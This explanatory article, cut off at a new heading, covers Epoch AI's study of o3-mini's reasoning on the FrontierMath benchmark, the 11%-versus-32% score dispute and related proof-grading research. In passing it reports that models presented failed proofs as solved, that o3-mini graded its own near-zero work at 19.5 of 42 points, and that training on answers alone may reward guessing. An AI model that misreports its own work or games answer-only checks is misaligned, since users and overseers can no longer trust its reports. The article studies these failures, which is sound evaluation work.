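# Epoch AI's "Beyond benchmark scores": what mathematicians found in o3-mini's reasoning

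## FrontierMath and the disputed o3-mini score

*Beyond benchmark scores* is a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in artificial intelligence. Epoch asked mathematicians to read how o3-mini, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025, worked through problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard mathematics. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The mathematicians judged whether o3-mini's solutions showed an understanding of the mathematics or whether the model had reached right answers by guesswork and shortcuts. FrontierMath scores can't show which, because a program checks only the final answer. In early 2025 it was also unclear how many right answers o3-mini could get, since Epoch measured 11% and OpenAI measured 32%.

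### The problems and their ratings

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school pupils. The problems are original and cover most of modern mathematics, from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in category theory. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page for the 2025 version, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Until December 2024, the best score for any AI system was 2%.

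The FrontierMath set relevant to o3-mini has 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty. Epoch later added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. The tier labels are a little imprecise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, while Scientific American describes the third as research-level.

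The tiers are based on three ratings, which Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, explained in a Twitter thread quoted in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. "Background" is how much mathematics the solver must know, from advanced high school material to specialised research knowledge. "Creativity" is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and "execution" is the number of hours they would then need to compute the answer. The last two are estimates of human effort, and a model's effort may be spread differently. Language models have read far more mathematics than any one person, so a problem that defeats most mathematicians because they lack the background may be routine for a model. Second Thoughts, whose author once competed at international olympiad level and could not make sense of the FrontierMath problems, considered creativity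 the real remaining barrier.

Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private. Once a problem and its answer are online, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the model may then answer correctly from memory. Epoch published ten of the 300 problems as examples and told contributors not to put their problems in email or online editors.

Keeping the problems secret also means that few people can check them. David Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, found that the first public example made no sense as stated. It had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had told its author. In June 2026 Epoch finished an audit of the whole benchmark, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the audit had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models ranked much as before on the corrected version, but their scores went up, so the 2025 scores are probably somewhat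 too low for all models.

### Right answers without proofs

For each FrontierMath problem, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model earns one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Epoch also prompts the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but doesn't score the explanation.

Olympiad markers, by contrast, have to read proofs, because many IMO problems have no "answer" at all, and where there is one it is usually easy to guess and hard to prove. In the blog post *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), the IMO coordinator Evan Chen argued that a benchmark for machines can do without human-read proofs. Its problem-setters can assume that the solver has a computer and a great deal of reference knowledge. They can then ask for a number that nobody could find without first working out the right algorithm, so that writing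 the algorithm takes the place of writing the proof. Chen called this an imperfect substitute.

A standard puzzle shows where it can fail. The task is to find the largest number of regions that straight chords can make inside a circle when they join every pair of n points on it. For n = 1 to 5, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The obvious guess is that the number doubles each time, which gives 2^(n−1), but for n = 6 this formula gives 32 and the true count is 31.

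The correct formula comes from adding the chords one at a time. The circle starts as one region. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses inside the circle. The total is therefore one, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives a chord, and every four points give exactly one crossing (the diagonals of the quadrilateral they form), so

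$$R(n) = 1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}.$$

For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The doubling guess gives the right answer for five points, so a careful problem-setter would ask for six, or for a hundred. But someone who fits a polynomial of degree four to the same five counts gets the correct formula without having thought about chords or crossings, and correctly answers 31 for six points and 3,926,176 for a hundred. This is still a lucky guess, because the five counts don't show that the pattern is a polynomial of degree four rather than a doubling. A program that only compares numbers can't detect this gap, which a marker would see at once by reading the argument.

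FrontierMath's organisers knew about this. Mathematicians jokingly call it "engineer's induction" when someone checks a few cases and assumes the pattern continues, and Chen found the organisers ruthless about rejecting problems that could be solved this way. It is less clear how well they succeeded. One problem author, commenting on Matolcsi's *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, but noted that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he never fully absorbed this requirement. The commenter thought the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. Matolcsi had a related worry, because he had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones.

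### Eleven per cent or thirty-two

o3-mini is a reasoning model: before it answers, it writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace. OpenAI trains this series of models by large-scale reinforcement learning on such working, which means that training rewards the chains of thought that turn out well. Users can set o3-mini's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the disputed scores are for the high setting.

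In its release, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini (high), when prompted to use a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. A chart in the same release showed that the model solved about 9% on a single attempt without tools. Epoch then ran its own test of o3-mini (high) and got 11%.

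| Run by | Conditions | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | 180, according to Epoch | over 32% |
| OpenAI | no tools, one attempt | 180, according to Epoch | about 9% |
| OpenAI | no tools, eight attempts | 180, according to Epoch | 20% |
| Epoch AI | Python tool, Epoch's own scaffold | 290 | 11% |

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests and could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, meaning the software around the model that sets its prompt, tools and limits. It might have given the model more computing power for reasoning. The difference might also come from the choice of problems. Epoch ran its test on the 290 private problems in the February 2025 version, and says OpenAI used the 180 problems in an earlier version from November 2024. OpenAI did not name the set in its release.

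Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's 32% and Epoch's 11%. A score of p on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 3.5 percentage points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch's. The standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, so the 21-point gap is more than five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. OpenAI's 9% without tools, however, is well within sampling error of Epoch's 11%.

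That calculation treats the two sets as equally hard. The earlier 180 problems may have been easier, but they would have to be implausibly easy to close the gap. Epoch's 11% is about 32 right answers, and OpenAI's 32% is about 58. Suppose all 180 problems were kept in the later set of 300 and included every problem o3-mini solved for Epoch. Suppose they also included the ten public problems, which Epoch left out of its run, and that the model could solve all ten. It would still have only about 42 right out of 180, or 23%.

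This leaves the scaffold and the computing power, and there is some direct evidence that computing power mattered. Glazer replied to Matolcsi that OpenAI's high score came from drastically longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, and that the model often used the extra length to catch and correct its own mistakes. Epoch set a tighter limit on reasoning. In November 2025 it raised its budget tenfold, to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), because newer models kept hitting the limit, so o3-mini had presumably worked with about 100,000. Access to Python explains little by itself, since Epoch's run allowed it too.

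Something similar happened with o3, the larger model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of 25%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported in April 2025 that when Epoch tested the released version, the result again fell short of the announcement. So both of o3-mini's scores may well be accurate, but for two quite different ways of running it. The 11% is the better guide to what the public could do with o3-mini.

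### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's access to the benchmark was another possible explanation for its higher score, and a less innocent one. OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the 300 problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was then finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the statements. The 290 "private" problems in Epoch's test were therefore hidden from the public and other AI companies, but OpenAI could see them.

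Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticised Epoch for this. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules to keep their problems from leaking, and many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work and would receive it.

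Tamay Besiroglu answered for Epoch in the comments. "We made a mistake," he wrote. The contract had stopped Epoch from naming its funder, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell at least the mathematicians. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many experimental models and keeping whatever raises the score. Besiroglu wrote as if the held-back set, intended as a safeguard, already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score for o3 was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

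o3-mini's 11% score in Epoch's test is some evidence against the most serious suspicion, that the model had memorised the answers. If it had, it should have been able to produce them for Epoch too, with far less thinking, since many of the problems were probably the same. This argument assumes that OpenAI tested the same version it released. It also doesn't address the subtler worry that OpenAI used the benchmark to steer development.

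### Heuristic shortcuts

Even an undisputed score would not have shown how the model found its answers. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems, the hardest in the benchmark, and 32% of problems overall. If the Tier 3 figure was right, either the model was doing advanced mathematics or many of those problems could be solved by easier methods. In Epoch's own tests, however, o3-mini at medium effort solved Tier 1 problems much more often than those in Tiers 2 and 3.

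Glazer had already raised the second possibility around the time of the o3 announcement, before o3-mini came out. In a thread quoted by Second Thoughts, he wrote that about 40% of the problems models had solved so far were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. (These are shares of the solved problems, not success rates for each tier.) But he added that most of the Tier 3 "solutions", and many of those in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Second Thoughts asked him what he meant and had received no reply by the time of writing. Finding out how far his remark applied to o3-mini required reading the model's reasoning, and Epoch asked mathematicians to do that.

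## How mathematicians read o3-mini's solutions, and what they found

Epoch published the study in *Gradient Updates*, its weekly newsletter, no later than 11 June 2025. The findings below come from two summaries written that week, one by Stanislav Fedotov of Nebius Academy and one by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Neither summary gives how many solutions reached the right answer or how often each fault occurred.

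### Fourteen readers and 29 traces

According to Fedotov (2025), in *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*, Epoch gathered 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini (high) on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI supplied the raw traces.

That was unusual, because when OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it would not show users the raw chains of thought. A message in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a record of discussions among users of the proof-checking language Lean, quotes OpenAI's reasons, which included user experience and competitive advantage. A summary would have been little use to the mathematicians reading for Epoch, because it can leave out where a model stops deriving and starts guessing. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the company's decision to share the traces. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI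 #120*, he called lack of access a key obstacle to outside understanding of advanced AI and asked for more experiments with "special access".

The mathematicians were probably judging o3-mini's work on problems they had written themselves. In mid-March 2025, Glazer told Matolcsi that he was still writing up his analysis and was asking the people who wrote the problems for their views on the traces. He also said he had the traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run. If the study used those, the mathematicians were reading traces from the run that scored 32% for OpenAI, in which the model had much more room to reason than in Epoch's 11% run.

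### Well read, and quick to guess

The mathematicians found that o3-mini generally understood the problems and could find the right theorems for them. They did not think it had memorised the solutions. This is relevant to the worry about OpenAI's access to the problems, since the mathematicians could see the model working towards an answer.

The mathematicians were less impressed by how o3-mini used its knowledge. One, whose comment Epoch thought summed up the exercise, compared it to "a keen graduate student who has read extensively" and drops the names of many results and authors. The mathematician wrote that an expert soon notices that the student "hasn't deeply internalized the material" and is mostly repeating it. The mathematician praised the model for recognising relevant material but said it could not extend that material or apply it in a new way.

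The judgement that o3-mini was "mostly repeating" is compatible with the judgement that its work wasn't memorisation. A student who knows a theorem from a textbook still has to see that it applies to an unpublished problem, and o3-mini could often do that. The readers found it lacking at the next step, adapting a known theorem that doesn't quite fit.

o3-mini was also willing to experiment. It would quickly calculate something, or write a bit of code, to see where a problem was going. Fedotov considers this a good habit in a human mathematician too, and it is hard to disagree, since a few computed cases are often how a mathematician finds out what to prove.

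However, the model sometimes made a conjecture and used it without trying to prove it. This kind of shortcut gives the wrong answer to the circle puzzle at six points, and checking more cases does not always prevent the mistake. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who tested all forty values would feel safe assuming that it is always prime, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41².

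A solution that relies on a true but unproved conjecture earns the same point as a proof, though a false conjecture will usually make the answer wrong. FrontierMath tried to rule out such lucky guesses. A participant in a later *Zulip Chat Archive* discussion compared this task to inventing an amazing compression algorithm, in which one short number has to stand for a large amount of correct reasoning.

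The readers therefore confirmed that o3-mini used the "heuristic shortcuts" Glazer had complained of, but not necessarily his stronger claim that shortcuts accounted for most of the Tier 3 solutions. Confirming that would require knowing how many of the correct answers depended on a guess, and how many of those problems were in Tier 3.

o3-mini also made things up, and failed to reproduce formulas accurately. This is a different weakness from guessing. A model that guesses may know perfectly well that it has no proof, whereas one that misremembers a formula can reason carefully from it and still be wrong.

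"Beyond benchmark scores" concludes that o3-mini is an "erudite vibes-based reasoner", which knows a great deal but goes by what seems right. The model lacked the creativity and formality of professional mathematicians and was oddly wordy and repetitive. Mowshowitz listed similar weaknesses (precision, creativity and depth of understanding) but was more cheerful about them, writing that a well-read graduate student is not the final goal but "it's quite a place to already be".

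### Long traces and self-correction

Glazer had given a more favourable description three months earlier. He told Matolcsi that in the long traces from the high-scoring run, the model carried on a kind of internal dialogue and backtracked from its mistakes until it found a route to a solution that it was confident in.

Some of what the readers called repetitive may be the same behaviour. Going back over a step four times is tedious to read, even if the model finds the mistake the fourth time. Glazer also compared the model's long traces with its work on a smaller budget, while the mathematicians compared the model with their colleagues.

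His account surprised Matolcsi, who had tried olympiad problems on the public version of o3-mini (high), giving it a few attempts at each. The models had seemed to him completely unable to tell their own plausible fake reasoning from a good proof. He now supposed that they must have some slight ability to do so, which a long trace could amplify by repetition.

The arithmetic supports him, up to a point. Suppose the model checks a step n times (n odd), each check is right with probability p, and the model goes with the majority. The majority is right with probability

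$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With p = 0.6, only a little better than a coin toss, 25 checks give the right verdict about 85% of the time and 101 checks about 98%.

But the formula assumes that the checks are independent, and a model's checks on its own work are not. If o3-mini misremembers a formula, it will probably misremember it the same way when it rereads its work, and more rereading will only make it more confident. Running code is a better check because the computer's output doesn't depend on the model's memory. So the experimenting that the readers noticed may partly explain how o3-mini corrected its errors in the long traces.

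### Possible causes

"Beyond benchmark scores" calls it puzzling that a model with so much knowledge did so little with it. It asks why such models don't make more connections between subfields of mathematics or come up with new ideas.

Fedotov asks in reply whether anyone has trained them to. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o3-mini's training, so he reasons from open-source models. Developers usually train such models first to imitate worked solutions to undergraduate-level tasks, then use reinforcement learning to reward a correct answer in the correct format. He suspects this may produce a model that acts like a sneaky student who only cares about getting the task done, even by a random guess.

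For example, a model might get 80% of its training problems right by guessing from a pattern, but only 70% by attempting a full derivation, because a long derivation has more chances for error. If only the answer counts, training favours guessing. Rewarding valid arguments would favour the derivation, but someone or something would have to check them.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), another paper in Fedotov's digest, complicates this explanation. It trained Qwen-Math, an open-source mathematics model, with rewards for wrong answers, and separately with random rewards. The model's scores on a standard mathematics test rose in both cases. The model already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, solutions with more code tended to be right more often, and the faulty rewards led it to write even more code. Other models, without that useful habit, did not benefit. So training can strengthen a habit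 even when the reward doesn't single it out, and o3-mini's guessing might have come as much from the texts it learned from as from the way OpenAI scored its answers.

### How much 29 traces can show

Twenty-nine traces are a small sample, about a tenth of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Even if Epoch had drawn them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of a fault that appeared in 15 of them would be about 34% to 69%. Rare behaviour could be missed. If o3-mini had memorised one solution in ten, the chance of finding none among 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. So the readers' opinion is good evidence against widespread memorisation, but weaker evidence against the occasional leaked problem.

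How the traces were chosen matters more than their number. A set of mostly correct answers would show how the model succeeds, while a set of mostly failures would make it look careless. There are also only about two traces per reader. If only one mathematician read each trace, it would be hard to know whether a solution was weak or its reader was harsh. Having two mathematicians read each trace independently would have helped.

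Problem authors are in some ways the ideal readers, because they know where the difficulty lies and can see whether the model dealt with it or skipped it. But they also have a particular solution in mind, and may mistake an unfamiliar approach for a lack of insight. An author who tried to write a problem that nobody could guess also has some reason to be hard on a model that guessed it.

Errors in the problems could mislead the mathematicians reading the solutions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review by Epoch in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. Suppose the same was true of OpenAI's test set, and that no correct solution to those problems could match the stored answer. With a score of 32%, o3-mini failed on 68 of every hundred problems, and about 33 of those 68 would be faulty. Nearly half of its failures would then be on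 problems where even a correct solution would be marked wrong. This is close to the worst case, since a fatal error in a problem need not change its answer, and o3-mini would presumably have failed on many of these problems anyway. Still, the possibility is a reason for some caution about any explanation of why it failed. A problem's author might have noticed the error while reading a trace closely, though authors do miss such errors, as the first public example showed.

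Outsiders can't settle such doubts, because they can't judge a solution without seeing the problem. Epoch AI has published twelve of the benchmark's current 338 problems, and anyone can read how various models handled those. For the rest, Glazer hoped that the authors' comments on the traces would give the public some idea of what the models were doing. He told Matolcsi that he wasn't sure the secrecy justified such roundabout efforts. For future projects, he suggested testing all the models immediately on perhaps thirty new problems a month, then publishing the problems. Matolcsi liked the idea and proposed going further by using problems that require proofs. The model could write a one-page solution for an experienced competition marker to grade.

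On its *Gradient Updates* page, Epoch AI describes the newsletter's posts as shorter and more opinionated than its reports and papers, and says that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. The "vibes-based" verdict is therefore best taken as the informed opinion of the people who wrote the study.

Creativity is the hardest of the readers' judgements to test with problems of this kind. Epoch AI acknowledged in a later report on another company's model, *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, that it could not measure a model's ability to make interesting conjectures, generalise known results or apply a technique in a seemingly unrelated field. A FrontierMath problem requires an answer that its author already has, rather than a new conjecture or theory.

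### Whether a trace is the model's reasoning

Reading a model's traces assumes that the text is related to how the model got its answer. Researchers have seldom tested models by reading their traces. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), traces are usually used to get better answers rather than to evaluate the reasoning in them.

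In one sense, the trace certainly helps produce the answer, because a language model writes one token at a time and each new token depends on the text so far. An experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which Fedotov also describes, suggests which parts matter most. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-source model, on problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The model was quite uncertain what to write next at about a fifth of the positions in its traces. These were mostly places for words such as "since", "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively", where an argument can take a new direction. When the researchers reduced the randomness of the model's choices at those points, its scores fell more than when they reduced it elsewhere, so the "wait" before a model backtracks apparently does affect the result.

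But a trace can affect the answer without meaning what it seems to mean. Fedotov mentions another 2025 paper in which researchers trained a model on irrelevant reasoning traces and found that its final answers improved. Qwen-Math's code is a more concrete example. The model couldn't run the program it wrote, so it wrote down a predicted output. A reader who didn't know this would think a computer had checked the result.

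None of these experiments used o3-mini, and they don't affect all the mathematicians' findings equally. A wrong formula in a trace is wrong whatever went on inside the model. The finding about unproved conjectures is less secure, because the model may have had better grounds for a step than it wrote down. Fedotov notes that many mathematicians draft proofs with gaps and fill them in later. o3-mini had no reason to do so, because it was working towards a numerical answer and FrontierMath gives no credit for a proof. Its traces are therefore better evidence of how it looked for answers than of how well it could have written a proof.

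## Evidence from proofs, problem ratings and other models

### Proofs marked by experts

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested how well o3-mini and other models could write proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for the country's best school pupils. They ran the models within hours of the problems' release, so no model could have trained on the solutions. In the prompt, they warned the models that human judges would mark the work and that merely stating the result would not be enough.

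Each model tried each problem four times. Four experts, all with a background in national IMO teams or the final stage of selection for them, marked the anonymized solutions. Two of them marked each problem out of seven points. o3-mini (high) averaged 0.9 points out of 42, or about 2%, the lowest score of the six models. The best model, DeepSeek's R1, averaged only 2.0, so the scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks.

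The first version of the paper therefore reported that every model averaged below 5%. A later version covers eleven models. According to its abstract, none exceeded 30% and most were still below 5%. The top score rose because the researchers had added newer models.

For each failed solution, the judges recorded whether the first serious error was faulty logic, an unproved assumption, a miscalculation or a failure of creativity, meaning a hopeless strategy. Faulty logic was the most common. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it "trivial". The models' algebra was mostly good, but they assumed that patterns from small cases would continue, as o3-mini had in the FrontierMath traces, and tended to try the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

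Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented every problem as solved. o3-mini also graded inaccurately, even when Petrov and colleagues gave it a marking scheme and a correct solution. It gave its own attempts an average of 19.5 points, whereas the experts had given them 0.9.

Six problems are not many, and a score near zero can't show how often a model finds the right answer without being able to prove it. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, measured this directly. Seven evaluators read solutions to problems from the IMO shortlists, the pool from which each year's contest problems come. On problems with a definite answer, o3-mini got the answer right 48.3% of the time, but only 14.3% of those right answers came with a fully correct solution. These percentages could come from as few as two fully correct solutions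 among 14 right answers, so the 14.3% is a rough estimate. Across all the models, proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer, while invented facts were more common on problems that asked only for a proof. The kind of question may therefore partly explain o3-mini's guessing on FrontierMath.

The same researchers showed o3-mini pairs of solutions, one correct and one with an obvious fallacy, and it picked the correct one 52% of the time. At that rate, repeated checking would help little, since the majority verdict of 101 independent checks would be right only about 66% of the time. So if o3-mini corrected itself in its long traces, it probably didn't do so by recognizing invalid arguments.

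A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems with answers that a program could check. o3-mini answered 62.5% correctly, but only 9.5% of its solutions had both a correct answer and sound steps. Although 95% of its solutions passed the arithmetic check, 63% drew a general conclusion from special cases, such as claiming that an inequality always holds because it holds for a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Language models checked the steps, and their judgments agreed well with human labels on a trial set, though less well on arithmetic than on logic.

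Sheng and colleagues also tried giving the models theorems as hints. The right theorem raised o3-mini's score for sound solutions by up to 11%, while one or two theorems that were merely common in such problems lowered it. On inequalities, at least, o3-mini apparently still benefited from being told which theorem to use, although the mathematicians who read the FrontierMath traces had thought it good at finding the relevant one.

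### What the problem ratings show

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, so none of this tests how much a model knows. FrontierMath does test this, and its problem authors rated how much background, execution and creativity each problem demanded. Researchers can compare those ratings with a model's results on hundreds of problems, including the ones it failed, without relying on anyone's impression of a trace.

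Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* makes this comparison for Deep Think, a Google model that uses a lot of computing power on each answer. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The correlation between its success and the background rating was −0.22, so it did somewhat worse on problems that required more knowledge. The correlation was −0.24 for precision, meaning exact execution, and only −0.09 for creativity. Epoch saw a similar pattern in most of the models it had tested, but gives figures only for Deep Think.

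Deep Think failed hardly more often on problems rated as requiring more creativity. This could be a sign of originality, but Epoch AI suggests that knowledge can substitute for originality, because someone who already knows a trick doesn't have to think of it. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides that he had written himself and forgotten. An author may rate such a problem as highly creative when a model with broad knowledge only has to look up the idea.

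The other possibility is that the creativity ratings are noisy. People find it hard to say how original a problem is, and different authors may use a five-point scale differently. Random error in a rating pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{rating}}\;\rho_{\text{result}}}$$

Here each ρ is a reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences. Suppose creativity really mattered as much as background. For noise alone to shrink its correlation from −0.22 to −0.09, the creativity ratings would have to be much noisier than the background ratings, with only (0.09/0.22)², or about a sixth, of their reliability. But chance could also explain some of the difference. Epoch gives a p-value of 0.07 for the creativity figure, which implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the correlation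 could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to just above zero. If it is near −0.19, hardly any extra noise in the creativity ratings is needed to explain the difference.

The ratings therefore can't show whether these models lack originality. They are better evidence about knowledge and calculation, where the models failed more often on more demanding problems. Even these correlations are weak, and a problem's ratings would be a poor predictor of whether Deep Think could solve it.

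### Right numbers from wrong arguments

Individual solutions show more clearly what a model does when it doesn't know the trick, and anyone can check them if the problem is public. Epoch published several in its Deep Think report, commissioned by Google, and in an earlier report on Grok 4, commissioned by the model's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch kept editorial control of both reports. The unflattering examples are probably easier to trust than the praise, since they didn't serve either company's interests.

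One example, a variant of a public FrontierMath problem, concerns sorting numbers with a stack, a pile where only the top item is accessible. The numbers go onto the stack one by one, and before each is added, any smaller numbers on top move to the output. At the end, the remaining numbers move to the output from the top down. The sequence 2, 3, 1 comes out as 2, 1, 3, which still has one "descent", a place where a smaller number follows a larger one. Of the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3, only 2, 3, 1 still has a descent after sorting. The problem is about descents in much longer sequences.

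A solver can either recall a formula from a 2020 paper by Colin Defant or derive it. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, though in Epoch AI's example it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the answer for small cases and guessing the pattern. Epoch found the calculations impressive but noted that this approach avoids a deeper understanding of the subject. Such guessing isn't supposed to work on FrontierMath problems, but it worked on this one, which is easier than most.

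The second example comes from the 2024 IMO and needs almost no background knowledge. Turbo the snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he returns to the top, but he remembers where it was. The smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can get across is three.

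To do this, Turbo first walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so he only needs to get into the column below the monster. If the monster isn't in the first or last column, he can go round on the left or the right, and at least one way is open because the third row has only one monster. If the monster is at the edge, he instead goes down the board in a diagonal staircase until he gets across or meets a second monster. If he meets one, the rest of its row is safe, so on the third attempt he can follow that row back to the edge column and go straight down.

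Epoch AI gave Grok 4 the problem ten times. Its solution was wrong every time, though in several runs it gave the correct answer, three. Its plan was to use two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns, then zigzag between them on the third. This fails if the two monsters are diagonally next to each other. In four of its ten runs, Deep Think also answered three. It too began with two neighbouring columns, then argued that a third attempt must succeed, but it never described that attempt.

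Deep Think would have received four points out of ten for this problem under final-answer grading and none under proof grading. The models may have remembered the answer, three, rather than guessed it. The problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended, so Deep Think could have recalled the number and made up an argument for it.

The mathematicians Epoch hired to try Grok 4 described it much as others had described o3-mini. Bartosz Naskręcki and Greta Panova were impressed by the literature Grok 4 could find, some of it obscure. But Panova wrote that it had mastered "handwaving and proofs by intimidation", and Naskręcki found its reasoning "full of gaps" even when he pressed it to justify a conclusion.

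### Signs of originality

The best evidence that o3-mini could be original comes from Dan Romik, a mathematician who tested Deep Think, a newer model, for Epoch. He gave Deep Think two problems of his own, about as hard as those in Tier 4. It solved the first by recognising known techniques and applying them heuristically. It did not solve the second, which Romik thought needed more creative leaps and original thinking. He had been amazed when o3-mini solved that problem.

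This counts against the view that o3-mini could only repeat what it had read, and Romik was well placed to judge what his own problem demanded. But the evidence comes from one problem, and Epoch AI doesn't describe o3-mini's solution, which may have relied on a guess or on a result that Romik didn't know. Deep Think's failure doesn't settle the question, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

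Other models have also found neat solutions. One problem from the 2025 AIME is to find where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets its image after a 60° rotation about the origin, in a certain quadrant. Grok 4 and earlier models worked out the equation of the rotated curve and solved a quartic. A clever student would notice that the parabola's symmetry makes the rotation equivalent to a reflection, so the point must lie on the mirror line, which leaves only a quadratic. Deep Think was the first model Epoch had seen take a similar shortcut, using the fact that rotation preserves distance from the origin.

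*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looked for such insights in 478 brainteasers that people can solve either with a clever idea or by trying many possibilities. All seven models tested, which did not include o3-mini, solved a good share without brute force, and the stronger models used brute force less. But the puzzles came from a public website, so some of the clever ideas may have been in the models' training data.

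### Labelling traces sentence by sentence

Other researchers have analysed traces more systematically than Epoch's mathematicians did, by assigning each sentence to one of a fixed set of categories so that they can count habits and compare successful solutions with failed ones. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-type problems. The categories, such as planning, exploring and verifying, come mostly from research on how people solve problems. GPT-5's labels agreed with those of human annotators on about 86% of a test set.

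The most useful finding is that in correct solutions, a model that had just explored (tried out an idea it was unsure of) more often took stock or analysed the problem again. In incorrect solutions, it more often carried on calculating or stopped. This second pattern resembles o3-mini's habit of making a conjecture and using it without proof, which suggests that the habit may lead to wrong answers as well as a lack of rigour. The finding doesn't prove this, since a hard problem could cause both the hasty step and the wrong answer.

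o3-mini was one of the 15 models, but Li and colleagues could label only its finished answers, because OpenAI hides the reasoning. Exploring made up about 1% of those answers, against 9% to 14% of the text from reasoning models with open traces. Without the raw traces that OpenAI gave Epoch, then, outsiders would have seen very little of o3-mini's guesswork.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled 15,282 responses from small open models. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves and expressed doubt far more often than comparable ordinary models. But they were no better at matching their confidence to the strength of their arguments, which fits the USAMO result that models claimed success every time.

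Labelling has also produced some evidence that models do more than repeat familiar methods. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) used slightly reworded problems, some of which could no longer be solved by the old method. Six models did worse on those, as one would expect if they had memorised the method. But they also changed their approach more than on problems where the old method still worked, using a different mix of moves such as splitting into cases or working backwards. The models seem to have detected that the problem was different, even when they couldn't solve it.

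## What the scores foretold about AI mathematics

### From FrontierMath to the olympiad

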